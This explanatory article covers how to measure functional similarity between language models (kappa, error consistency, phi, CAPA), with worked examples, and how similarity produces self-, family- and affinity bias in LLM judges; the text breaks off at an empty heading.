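# Measuring how similar language models are, and how that similarity biases language-model judges

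## What it means for models to be similar, and why judges make it matter

In evaluation, two language models are similar when they give the same answers to the same questions, especially the same wrong answers. People who compare models usually report only the share of questions each one gets right, which doesn't show whether the models fail on the same questions.

The difference matters in practice because language models now grade one another. A company comparing replies from ten chatbots will often ask an eleventh model to grade them. The grading model is the *judge*, and each model it grades is a *candidate*. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as one candidate, it may miss errors from that candidate that it would have caught in another, which would make the ranking wrong.

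### Items, options and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, for testing models. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, covers two main formats. In a multiple-choice evaluation, the model selects from a few given answers. An open-ended evaluation allows many correct responses, so no simple program can check them.

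With a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can see how much probability a language model puts on each option, as well as which one it picks. The model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, so after a question with four options it might put 0.70 on A, 0.20 on B, 0.06 on C and 0.04 on D. The most probable option usually counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of items on which that option matches the *reference answer*, the known correct one. A second model might put 0.30 on A and slightly less on each of the others. It would also answer A and get the same score on this item, even though it is close to guessing.

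Accuracy also discards which items a model got wrong. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two models with 50% accuracy may fail on entirely different items. Here are three invented models, P, Q and R, on a test of four items:

| Item | Reference answer | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | C |
| 2 | D | D | D | B |
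| 3 | B | C | C | B |
| 4 | C | A | A | C |

All three models have an accuracy of 50%. P and Q fail on the same two items and pick the same wrong options, so Q adds nothing to P. P and R never fail on the same item, so one of them is always right, though someone who consulted both would still have to work out which answer is right. Similarity can also fall between these two cases. If Q had answered D on item 3, it would still fail where P fails, but with a different mistake.

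### Outputs and inner workings

The table compares models by *functional similarity*, which is how similar two models' outputs are on the same inputs. *Representational similarity* is how similar their activations are, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute while it processes an input. Two models can be similar in one way but not the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys both kinds.

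Activations are hard to compare because the number at a given position in a vector has no fixed meaning across networks. Two networks can hold the same information but look unrelated when compared number by number, because every vector in one is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which transformations to ignore. Outputs mostly avoid this problem because, on a multiple-choice question, option B means the same thing for both models.

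One kind of similarity does not guarantee the other. Models with quite different activations can give the same answers. If two models answer differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises wholly in the final layer, which turns activations into answers. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on any functional measure may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. A similarity score therefore describes how similar two models are on a particular test.

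Functional similarity is more practical for studying judges because measuring it requires only the models' outputs. Many commercial models are available only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, while the company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that define the model) private. Without the weights, researchers can't inspect a model's activations, but they can still send it questions and compare its answers with those of other models, including models with different architectures. Goel and colleagues chose functional similarity for these reasons when they built CAPA, a measure that uses the probabilities models assign to the answer options.

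They also rely on an argument from Geirhos and colleagues (2020) that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so shared mistakes can serve as a proxy for shared mechanisms. That seems reasonable as a working hypothesis, but the inference is weaker for any particular pair of models, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

### What a judge does

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. The prompt contains the item, one or two candidate answers, and instructions about what counts as good. The judge writes back a verdict, often with a short explanation. Verdicts come in three common forms:

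- **Right or wrong.** The judge reads one answer and decides whether it is correct.
- **A mark on a scale.** A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10, covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.
- **The better of two.** The judge reads two answers to the same item and picks one, or declares a tie.

Averaging over all items gives the candidate's *judge score*: the share of answers marked right, the mean mark, or the share of wins.

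The choice between these forms depends partly on how many judgments each requires. In the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten candidates make 45 pairs per item, and a hundred make 4,950. Marking answers singly avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the marks are likely to change if the evaluator switches judge models.

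When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers from one model in both orders, and GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. To correct for this, they ran every comparison twice and recorded a win only for an answer that won in both positions. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) prefer marking each answer on its own for tasks where no second answer exists to compare, or where the evaluator needs a finer scale than "better" and "worse".

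An evaluator can add a reference answer to any of the three. The judge then mostly checks whether the candidate's answer contains what the reference contains. Without a reference, the judge relies on its own internal model of a good answer and whatever the prompt specifies (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries*).

### Why evaluators use judges, often without a reference

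Expert human grading is slow and expensive. Dev and colleagues found that their best automatic grader matched or beat non-expert humans in several cases while using less than a thousandth of the time and money, although the comparison with humans was a small pilot.

Simple programs are cheaper still but brittle. Exact string matching looks for the reference answer inside the candidate's text, and Verga and colleagues found that it unfairly penalised their company's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style when the reference used the American one. Older metrics that count overlapping words fail in similar ways. Many items also have no single correct answer to match against. For example, one question in the MT-bench test set of Zheng and colleagues asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and many different posts would be acceptable. Evaluators working on such tasks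 tend to use a judge without a reference, because the alternative is to pay people to read everything.

Early results supported using language models as judges. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts was about 70% when the candidates were nearly equal in strength, and approached 100% only when one was much better. It was therefore least reliable for candidates ranked close together, which is where people most want an answer.

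In a small mathematics test from the same study, GPT-4 was misled by the candidate's wrong answer and accepted it in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 write its own solution first and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. Current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, but a judge without a reference can still only check an answer against what it would accept as true, so a mistake it shares with the candidate will look correct. NAAIMES still advises evaluators to validate a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample.

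### Three kinds of favouritism

*Self-preference* is a judge favouring its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. A strong model may give its own answers high marks simply because they are good. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) therefore count a judge as biased only if it scores its own text above text that an independent grader, such as a human expert, considers just as good. They criticise several earlier studies for confusing self-preference with real differences in quality. Self-preference is common among judges but not universal. With quality accounted for, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and the small Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

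*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour other models from its own developer or model line. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates it from self-preference by never showing a judge its own text. The two tend to appear together in ordinary evaluations. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, used three judges, two of which were also being evaluated. One of those two, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, favoured itself by roughly twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard, after adjustment for its general strictness and for how highly the other judges rated it. It also ranked its sibling gpt-5.6-luna second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* could not determine whether this higher ranking reflected family preference or an honest disagreement about quality, and it describes gpt-5.6-luna's combined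 rank as its least trustworthy number.

*Affinity bias* is a judge's tendency to favour models that are measurably similar to it, whoever made them. Goel and colleagues took the term from research on human interviewers, who tend to prefer candidates with knowledge and traits like their own. The three kinds of bias overlap, because a model is most similar to itself and models from the same family often share training data and design. Some apparent family preference may therefore be affinity bias.

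Anyone can look up who made a model, but measuring similarity requires comparing models' answers, and similar models do not always come from the same company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

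### Leaving the judge out of its own ranking

The first reports of self-preference were tentative. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates given by model judges with those given by humans. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers concluded that their data could not settle whether models favour their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported the effect described in its title. That year Verga and colleagues also found that GPT-4, acting as judge, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked that version fourth.

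Kim and colleagues report that many papers now use a separate model as judge to avoid self-preference. According to Goel and colleagues, popular leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 rely on a related assumption, that the problem disappears when the judge is not among the models being ranked. Verga and colleagues replaced the single judge with a panel of three models from three developers. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) use a stricter rule that excludes every judge made by the candidate's own vendor, and they say this design rules out self-preference. Merely hiding the candidates' names is much less effective. It removed about eight percent of the bias in a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

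Excluding the judge from the ranking removes self-preference, and excluding its whole vendor also removes family preference. Neither rule removes affinity bias. Suppose P judges Q and R on the earlier four-item table without reference answers and, as a simplification, marks an answer right whenever it matches the one P would have given. Q then scores four out of four and R scores zero, though each is right on two items. This error can occur even when the three models come from different companies and the evaluation therefore satisfies both rules.

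Real judges also read the candidate's reasoning, and a good argument can sometimes lead them to accept an answer they would not have produced, so the distortion should be smaller than in the table. But Goel and colleagues found that, even after controlling for the candidates' accuracy, judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The control is essential because a strong candidate will resemble a strong judge simply by being right on most of the same items, and will deserve its high score.

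## Computing the agreement between two models

To compute how similar two models are, an evaluator needs both models' answers to each item. Measures of similarity differ in what they count as agreement and in how much they subtract for agreement by chance.

One invented example can run through all of them. Models S and T answer 100 questions with four options each:

| | T right | T wrong | Total |
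|---|---|---|---|
| **S right** | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| **S wrong** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

S and T choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 15 questions that both get wrong. S is 80% accurate and T is 60% accurate.

### Same-answer agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two models give the same answer. S and T give the same answer on the 55 questions they both get right and on 9 they both get wrong, so their agreement is 64/100 = 0.64. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human experts this way.

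Raw agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of items and are independent, so one model's success on an item doesn't change the other's chance of success. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items, while two independent models with 50% accuracy will both be right on only 25%. Agreement also includes matching mistakes, which bring the two rates to 0.81 and 0.33 if there are four options and wrong answers are random. The more accurate pair would therefore look more alike than S and T, whose agreement is 0.64, even though its models are independent. Ranking pairs of models by raw agreement would mostly rank them by accuracy.

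The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could be left over:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Goel and colleagues point out that several measures share this formula, including Cohen's kappa, error consistency and CAPA. These measures differ only in how they define the formula's two quantities.

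### Cohen's kappa and the order of the options

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters who sort cases into named categories. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, gives the example of two doctors who classify tumour samples and agree on 70% of them. The first doctor answers "benign" 40% of the time and the second 50%, so if their verdicts were independent, they would both say "benign" on 20% of samples and both say "malignant" on 30%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

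This works because "benign" means the same thing for every sample. Option B in a multiple-choice test has no constant meaning, because the test's author can list the options in any order, so kappa depends on that order. Suppose the correct answers and the models' wrong choices are both spread evenly over the letters A to D. S and T then each use every letter 25 times, chance agreement is 0.25, and kappa is (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.52. Now suppose the models choose the same answers as before, but the test's author always puts the correct one at A, and the models' mistakes are spread evenly over B, C and D. Chance agreement rises to 0.51 and kappa falls to 0.27.

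In the shuffled layout, kappa also fails to remove the effect of accuracy. Chance agreement stays at 0.25 however accurate the models are, so the two independent models with 90% accuracy would get a kappa of 0.75. Kappa is calculated without using the correct answers, which is reasonable for a survey, where there are none, but makes it a poor fit for a test.

### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) solved both problems by reducing every answer to right or wrong. They tested whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. Networks with different architectures were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with humans than expected by chance.

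Their measure, *error consistency*, counts two models as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. S and T agree in this sense on 55 + 15 = 70 of the 100 questions. Chance agreement follows from the two accuracies. Independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which makes 0.56. Error consistency is therefore

(0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.32

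The two accuracies stay separate in this calculation. An older measure, Scott's pi, pools the two raters and computes chance as if both came from a single source. Goel and colleagues explain why that is wrong for comparing models with a case of two-option items. One pair of models has accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8, and another pair has 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose each pair agrees on 40% of the items. Pooling gives both pairs an average accuracy of 0.5, hence a chance agreement of 0.5 and a score of −0.20. With separate accuracies, chance agreement for the unequal pair is only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so that pair scores 0.12 and the equal pair still scores −0.20. The unequal pair is more similar than its accuracies would predict, and pooling hides this. (The original version of the example assumes 50% agreement, which the unequal pair can't reach, and at one point it names the wrong pair as the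 more similar.)

The main weakness of error consistency is that it counts all wrong answers as the same. If two models are right on the same 50 questions and wrong on the same other 50, their error consistency is 1.00, even if they never choose the same wrong option. This is a serious gap when studying judges, because there is no particular reason to expect a judge that would choose wrong answer B to accept wrong answer C.

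Error consistency is also undefined when both models are always right or both are always wrong, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using items on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing.

### The correlation of errors

Another option is to write each model's results as a string of ones and zeros, with one for a right answer, and correlate the two strings. For data of this kind the ordinary correlation coefficient has its own name, *phi*. It compares the product of the two agreeing cells of the table with the product of the two disagreeing cells:

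(55 × 15 − 25 × 5)/√(80 × 20 × 60 × 40) = 700/1,960 = 0.36

The phi of 0.36 and the error consistency of 0.32 have the same numerator, up to a constant, and differ only in their denominators, so one is not independent support for the other. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) derives the relation for judges and human graders, and the same algebra applies to two models' records of right and wrong answers. A kappa computed on such data is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when both sides have the same share of ones. The gap between 0.32 and 0.36 therefore comes from S being more accurate than T. The paper also shows that Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations and the Matthews correlation coefficient all reduce to phi on two-valued data, so reporting several of them adds no information.

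Phi has the same blind spot as error consistency, because the ones and zeros don't record which wrong option a model chose.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim and colleagues took only the items that both models fail and measured how often the two wrong answers are the same. For S and T this is 9/15 = 0.60. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match one time in three, well below 0.60.

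When questions have different numbers of options, the baseline is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the test, where k is the number of options in a question. One of the two test sets had between three and ten options per question, with ten in over 80% of cases, and its baseline was 0.127. An agreement of 0.40 would be very high on that test but unremarkable on one with four options per question, so agreement is hard to interpret without the baseline. The baseline is averaged over all questions, but agreement is measured only on those that both models got wrong. If questions with many options are harder, they will be over-represented among those questions, and the true baseline will be somewhat lower than the calculated one.

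The measure's advantage over raw agreement is that shared correct answers can't raise it. But it ignores the 30 questions that only one of S and T got right, which are the most direct evidence that the two models differ. Two models that fail together on only 2 of 100 questions, and choose the same wrong option both times, would get a perfect 1.00. The measure can also rest on very few questions. With 15 joint failures, one changed answer moves it by 0.07.

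### Divergences between probabilities

All of these measures use only the option each model chose and ignore the probabilities behind the choice. Goel and colleagues give two examples. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two options and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49, they count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are almost identical. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 counts as agreeing with one that assigns 0.51 and 0.49, though the first is nearly certain and the second is nearly undecided.

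Two standard statistical measures compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for each option, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero for identical distributions, but it changes if the models swap places and becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to an option that has nonzero probability under the first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the midpoint between them. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. It gives sensible values for the two examples, 0.0003 for the near-identical pair and 0.27 for the other.

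Neither divergence corrects for accuracy. Two strong models will both put most of their probability on the correct options, so their divergence will be small even if their mistakes have nothing in common. In the S and T example, if each model puts all its probability on its chosen option, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 on every question where they match and 1 on every other question. The average is 0.36, which is one minus the raw agreement of 0.64, so it adds nothing to the raw agreement figure. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to adjust such a measure for accuracy without losing its useful mathematical properties.

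### How CAPA works

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, written κp) to correct for accuracy, treat different wrong answers as disagreement, and use the models' probabilities. It keeps the formula of the kappa family but redefines the two quantities in it.

**Observed agreement.** On each item, multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products. Then average over all items:

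observed agreement = average over items of [p₁(A)·p₂(A) + p₁(B)·p₂(B) + …]

Suppose one model gives options A to D of an item probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.30, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option and adding the products gives 0.210 + 0.048 + 0.014 + 0.009 = 0.28. This is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A measure that uses only the chosen options would put their agreement on this item at 1, because both models give A the highest probability.

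**Chance agreement.** Let p̄₁ be the average probability that the first model puts on the correct option, taken over all items, and p̄₂ the same for the second. CAPA imagines two independent models that put exactly these probabilities on the correct option every time and divide the rest equally among the wrong options. Their expected agreement is

chance agreement = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)·(1 − p̄₂)·m

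where m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over all items, and k is again the number of options. The factor m is the chance that two random wrong answers coincide. Without it, the formula would assume that models always make the same mistake when they are both wrong.

**The score.**

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Computing chance agreement requires the correct answers, although computing observed agreement doesn't. CAPA therefore needs a set of items with reference answers, even when it is used to predict how a judge will behave on items that have none.

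A score of 0 means that the two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. A positive score means they agree more often, and a negative score means they agree less often. Independence is a strong assumption, because if some questions are hard for every model, the score tends to be positive even for models with no special connection.

Goel and colleagues used a public Hugging Face leaderboard that stores the logarithm of the likelihood each model gave each option. They rescaled these values into probabilities that add up to 1 for each question. For a model whose provider publishes only text, an evaluator can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, which gives CAPA on *hard labels*. The average probability on the correct option is then the accuracy, and on two-option items, where m is 1, the score equals error consistency.

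S and T come without probabilities, so hard labels are the only choice. Observed agreement is the raw 0.64. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.507, and

κp = (0.640 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507) = 0.27

This is the same value that Cohen's kappa had when the correct answer was always option A and the mistakes were evenly spread. The two match because CAPA on hard labels in effect relabels the options as "correct" and "wrong", which mean the same thing on every item, and assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

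To see how the measures differ, keep the table of right and wrong answers as it is and change only how often S and T share a wrong option:

| Same wrong option, out of 15 | Same-answer agreement | Error consistency | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

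Error consistency is the same in every row. Random choice among the wrong options would produce 5 shared mistakes, and CAPA is already 0.19 in that row because S and T tend to fail on the same questions. So about 0.19 of their score of 0.27 comes from failing on the same questions, and the remaining 0.08 comes from making the same mistakes on them. CAPA alone doesn't separate these two sources, so an evaluator who cares mainly about shared mistakes should also report how often the models agree when both are wrong.

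### An example with probabilities

Goel and colleagues work through a small example with two models, here called U and V, and two items with two options each. The first option is correct on item 1, and the second is correct on item 2.

| | U | V | Correct option | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | first | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Item 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | second | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

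Observed agreement is the average overlap, 0.61. U puts 0.9 and 0.2 on the correct options and V puts 0.7 and 0.4, so both average 0.55. With two options, m is 1, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

Both models choose the first option both times, so they are right together once and wrong together once. Error consistency is 1.00. Cohen's kappa is undefined here because both models use only the same one category, so their chance agreement is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The paper lists the result as 0.00.

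U and V both have an accuracy of 50%, yet each puts an average of 0.55 on the correct option. The average is higher because a model gets some credit for the probability it puts on the correct option even when it chooses the wrong one. The paper's appendix states that this average can't exceed the accuracy, but its own example contradicts that claim. The average is close to the accuracy if a model is well *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

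Goel and colleagues see the gap between 1.00 and 0.21 as evidence that error consistency overestimates similarity by ignoring probabilities. But CAPA would also be 1.00 here if it were computed on hard labels, so the whole difference comes from how confident U and V are. It isn't obvious that a measure of similarity should depend so strongly on their confidence.

### Variants for other kinds of test

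In classification tasks, the categories mean the same thing for every item, such as positive, neutral and negative for reviews. CAPA then runs over the classes instead of the options, and m uses the number of classes. Goel and colleagues mention that the assumption of equally likely mistakes could be replaced here with the rate at which each model uses each wrong class.

**Exact match.** If models write short free answers and a program compares the strings, the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited. Two independent models would almost never make the same mistake, so the second term of chance agreement disappears and only the product of the accuracies remains. This version uses no probabilities because they are hard to compute over whole strings. If the counts for S and T had come from an exact-match test, chance agreement would be 0.48 and the score would be (0.64 − 0.48)/0.52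 = 0.31. A shared wrong answer is more surprising when there are more possible wrong answers. The variant assumes that comparing strings is a fair way to tell whether two answers are the same, which holds for numbers and names but not for longer text.

It's easy to pick the wrong variant of CAPA. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use CAPA to compare a model's answers across languages. In their example, which has six items and three fixed classes, two raters both answer five items correctly and give different wrong answers on the sixth. They use the exact-match formula, which gives 0.45, but the classification formula fits the data better and gives 0.43. The difference is small here but grows when models make more mistakes. Choosing a different measure changes the result far more than choosing a different variant. On the same six items, Cohen's kappa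 is 0.71 and error consistency is 1.00.

**More than two models.** For a group, Goel and colleagues average observed agreement over all pairs, average chance agreement over all pairs, and put the two averages into the formula. The group score can hide large differences between pairs. For example, the invented models P, Q and R from the earlier four-item test each have an accuracy of 50%. If every item has four options, P and Q, which give identical answers, have a CAPA of 1.00 on hard labels, while R, which never agrees with either of them, scores −0.50 with both. The score for all three together is exactly 0, the same as for a group of independent models. Anyone assembling a panel of judges should therefore look at every pair.

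CAPA is a ratio, so when a test covers several subjects, the average of the subjects' scores generally differs from the score for the whole test. Mishra and colleagues pool all the items before computing CAPA, which keeps a small subject with an extreme score from having too much influence.

### CAPA mixes confidence with similarity

A natural check on any measure of similarity is to compare a model with itself. Take a model that answers two-option items, always puts 0.8 on one option and 0.2 on the other, and is right half the time. Its overlap with an exact copy of itself is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Chance agreement is 0.50, so its CAPA is 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. The score depends entirely on the model's confidence:

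| Probability on the chosen option | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPA of the model with its copy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

In the example with U and V, V is more similar to U than to itself by CAPA. V's overlap with itself is 0.58 on the first item and 0.52 on the second, an average of 0.55, and its CAPA with itself is 0.09. Its CAPA with U was 0.21.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA reaches 1 only in the limit of complete certainty, but they argue that two models nearly certain of the same option should score higher than two that each give it a probability of 0.8. Observed agreement is the probability that two sampled answers match, and two unsure models would give different answers fairly often. This is a coherent definition of agreement, but it is less convincing as a definition of similarity, because an exact copy ought to get the highest score.

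The same feature makes CAPA less useful on the two examples that motivated the use of probabilities. The near-identical models, with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 against 0.51 and 0.49, have an overlap of 0.4998, while the near-certain model and the coin-tossing one have an overlap of 0.5098. CAPA is an improvement in that it no longer treats the first pair as opposites, but it barely distinguishes the two pairs, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence separated easily.

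Mishra and colleagues describe two models that answer three items with three options each. On every item, both models give 0.50 to the correct option, but one puts 0.45 on one wrong option and 0.05 on the other, while the second model does the reverse. Measures that use only the chosen options show perfect agreement, whereas CAPA is −0.128. The researchers attribute the negative score to the models' conflicting second choices, which does explain the sign. But each model scores only +0.128 with itself, so a reader who took −0.128 to mean "slightly less similar than chance" would miss that the models differ almost as much as models this unsure can.

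This matters most when the models in a study differ in confidence. Goel and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on their leaderboard data, while models with further training to follow instructions were overconfident. Two overconfident models that share most of their answers will get a higher CAPA than two calibrated models that share exactly as many. A difference in CAPA between the two groups may therefore reflect confidence rather than similarity. The simplest protection is to recompute CAPA on hard labels and see whether the conclusion holds. Reporting each model's score with itself also helps, and requires only the probabilities already collected.

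### Why the score rarely approaches −1 or 1

In principle CAPA ranges from −1 to 1, but most pairs of models could never get near either end. P and R from the earlier test shared no answers and still scored only −0.50. To reach −1, two models would need no overlap and a chance agreement of exactly 0.5. Error consistency has the same problem. If one model is right on 90% of two-option items and the other always gives the opposite answer, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Their error consistency is therefore −0.18/0.82 = −0.22, which looks like a mild difference even though the models never agree.

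Goel and colleagues offer a correction that they adapt from Safak. If observed agreement is at or above chance, the formula stays the same. If it is below chance, the divisor changes:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(chance agreement − minimum agreement)

The minimum agreement is p̄₁ + p̄₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Two models with high accuracies must agree on some items. If they are right on 80% and 60% of items, they must both be right on at least 40%. With the new divisor, P and R score −1, and so do the perfect opposites.

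The correction accounts only for forced agreement on correct answers. On two-option items, two models that are each right less than half the time must also share some wrong answers. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of confidence. If one model puts a probability of 0.8 on one option, another puts 0.8 on the opposite option, and each is right half the time, the pair scores −0.36 with or without the correction. Goel and colleagues consider the correction unnecessary for ordinary tests, because models trained to be accurate will always agree to some extent. They recommend it for preference judgments, where two models may well favor opposite answers.

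CAPA uses only half of what Safak proposed. His score also changes the divisor for agreement above chance, replacing the 1 with the highest agreement that the two raters' overall rates allow. Of S and T, one is right on 80 questions and the other on 60, so they must give different answers on at least 20, and their agreement can't exceed 0.80. This limits their CAPA to 0.59 and their error consistency to 0.55. With Safak's divisor, their CAPA would be 0.133/(0.800 − 0.507) = 0.45 instead of 0.27.

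Whether to make this second change depends on the question being asked. Cohen considered the same issue in 1960 and decided against it, reasoning that disagreement forced by different overall rates is still disagreement. That seems right for a judge and a candidate. A much more accurate judge will disagree with the candidate on many items, and a measure that removed this disagreement would overstate how often the two share a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether two models learned the same things, one less thoroughly than the other, may prefer the rescaled number.

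Verbal labels for these scores are unreliable. On a widely used scale from 1977, any kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair" agreement, which would include both scores for S and T, 0.27 and 0.32. Safak calls such scales arbitrary because they don't account for the range of scores possible for a particular pair of raters. A CAPA of 0.27 is nearly half the maximum for S and T, but only about a quarter of the maximum for two equally accurate models.

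## Choosing an independence baseline and stating the uncertainty

Error consistency and CAPA both subtract the agreement expected from two independent models, which they calculate from the models' accuracies alone. This treats all items as equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which can make two unrelated models look similar.

### Difficulty as a confounder

Suppose half the items in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get an easy item right 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. Within each half they err independently, so knowing that one model failed an easy item doesn't help predict whether the other did.

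| | Both right | Both wrong | Observed overlap | Chance overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Hard half | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Whole test | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.375 |

Each model is right on 60% of the whole test, so chance overlap is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and error consistency is 0.18/0.48 = 0.375. That is higher than the 0.32 of S and T, even though these two models are unrelated. CAPA has the same problem. If each item has four options and the models choose randomly among the wrong ones when they err, CAPA is 0.20 on the whole test and 0 on each half.

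Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it affects both models' results and so correlates them even if nothing else links them. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make flight software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independently written programs fail independently only if they are equally likely to fail on every input. The variance of that likelihood across inputs measures the departure from independence, so the departure depends more on how uneven the test is than on how hard it is on average. In the example, the chance of failure is 0.1 on easy items and 0.7 on hard ones, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09. Both models therefore fail on 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the items instead of 0.16.

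Some tests are very uneven in difficulty. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 very different networks on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. For 46.0% of the pictures, all or nearly all of the networks were right, and for another 11.5%, all or nearly all were wrong. In a separate set of networks trained under varied conditions, error consistency was around 0.7 whether the networks differed in architecture or only through random variation in the hardware. Removing the "trivial" and "impossible" pictures brought it close to zero for many pairs.

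That last result probably overstates the networks' independence, because the researchers used the networks' own answers to decide which pictures to remove. With three models, every remaining item would be a two-to-one split, so pairs of models would agree on a third of them on average, however similar the models are. With 11 or 13 models this effect is much smaller, but it still lowers agreement.

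The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong avoids the problem shown in the table, since it would be one in three in either half. But it rises when some wrong options are more tempting than others, even if the models are independent. If one wrong option on every item attracts 80% of mistakes and the other two attract 10% each, independent models will choose the same wrong option 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the time when both are wrong. An error in the answer key has a similar effect, because every competent model will give the same answer and be marked wrong.

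### Item response theory

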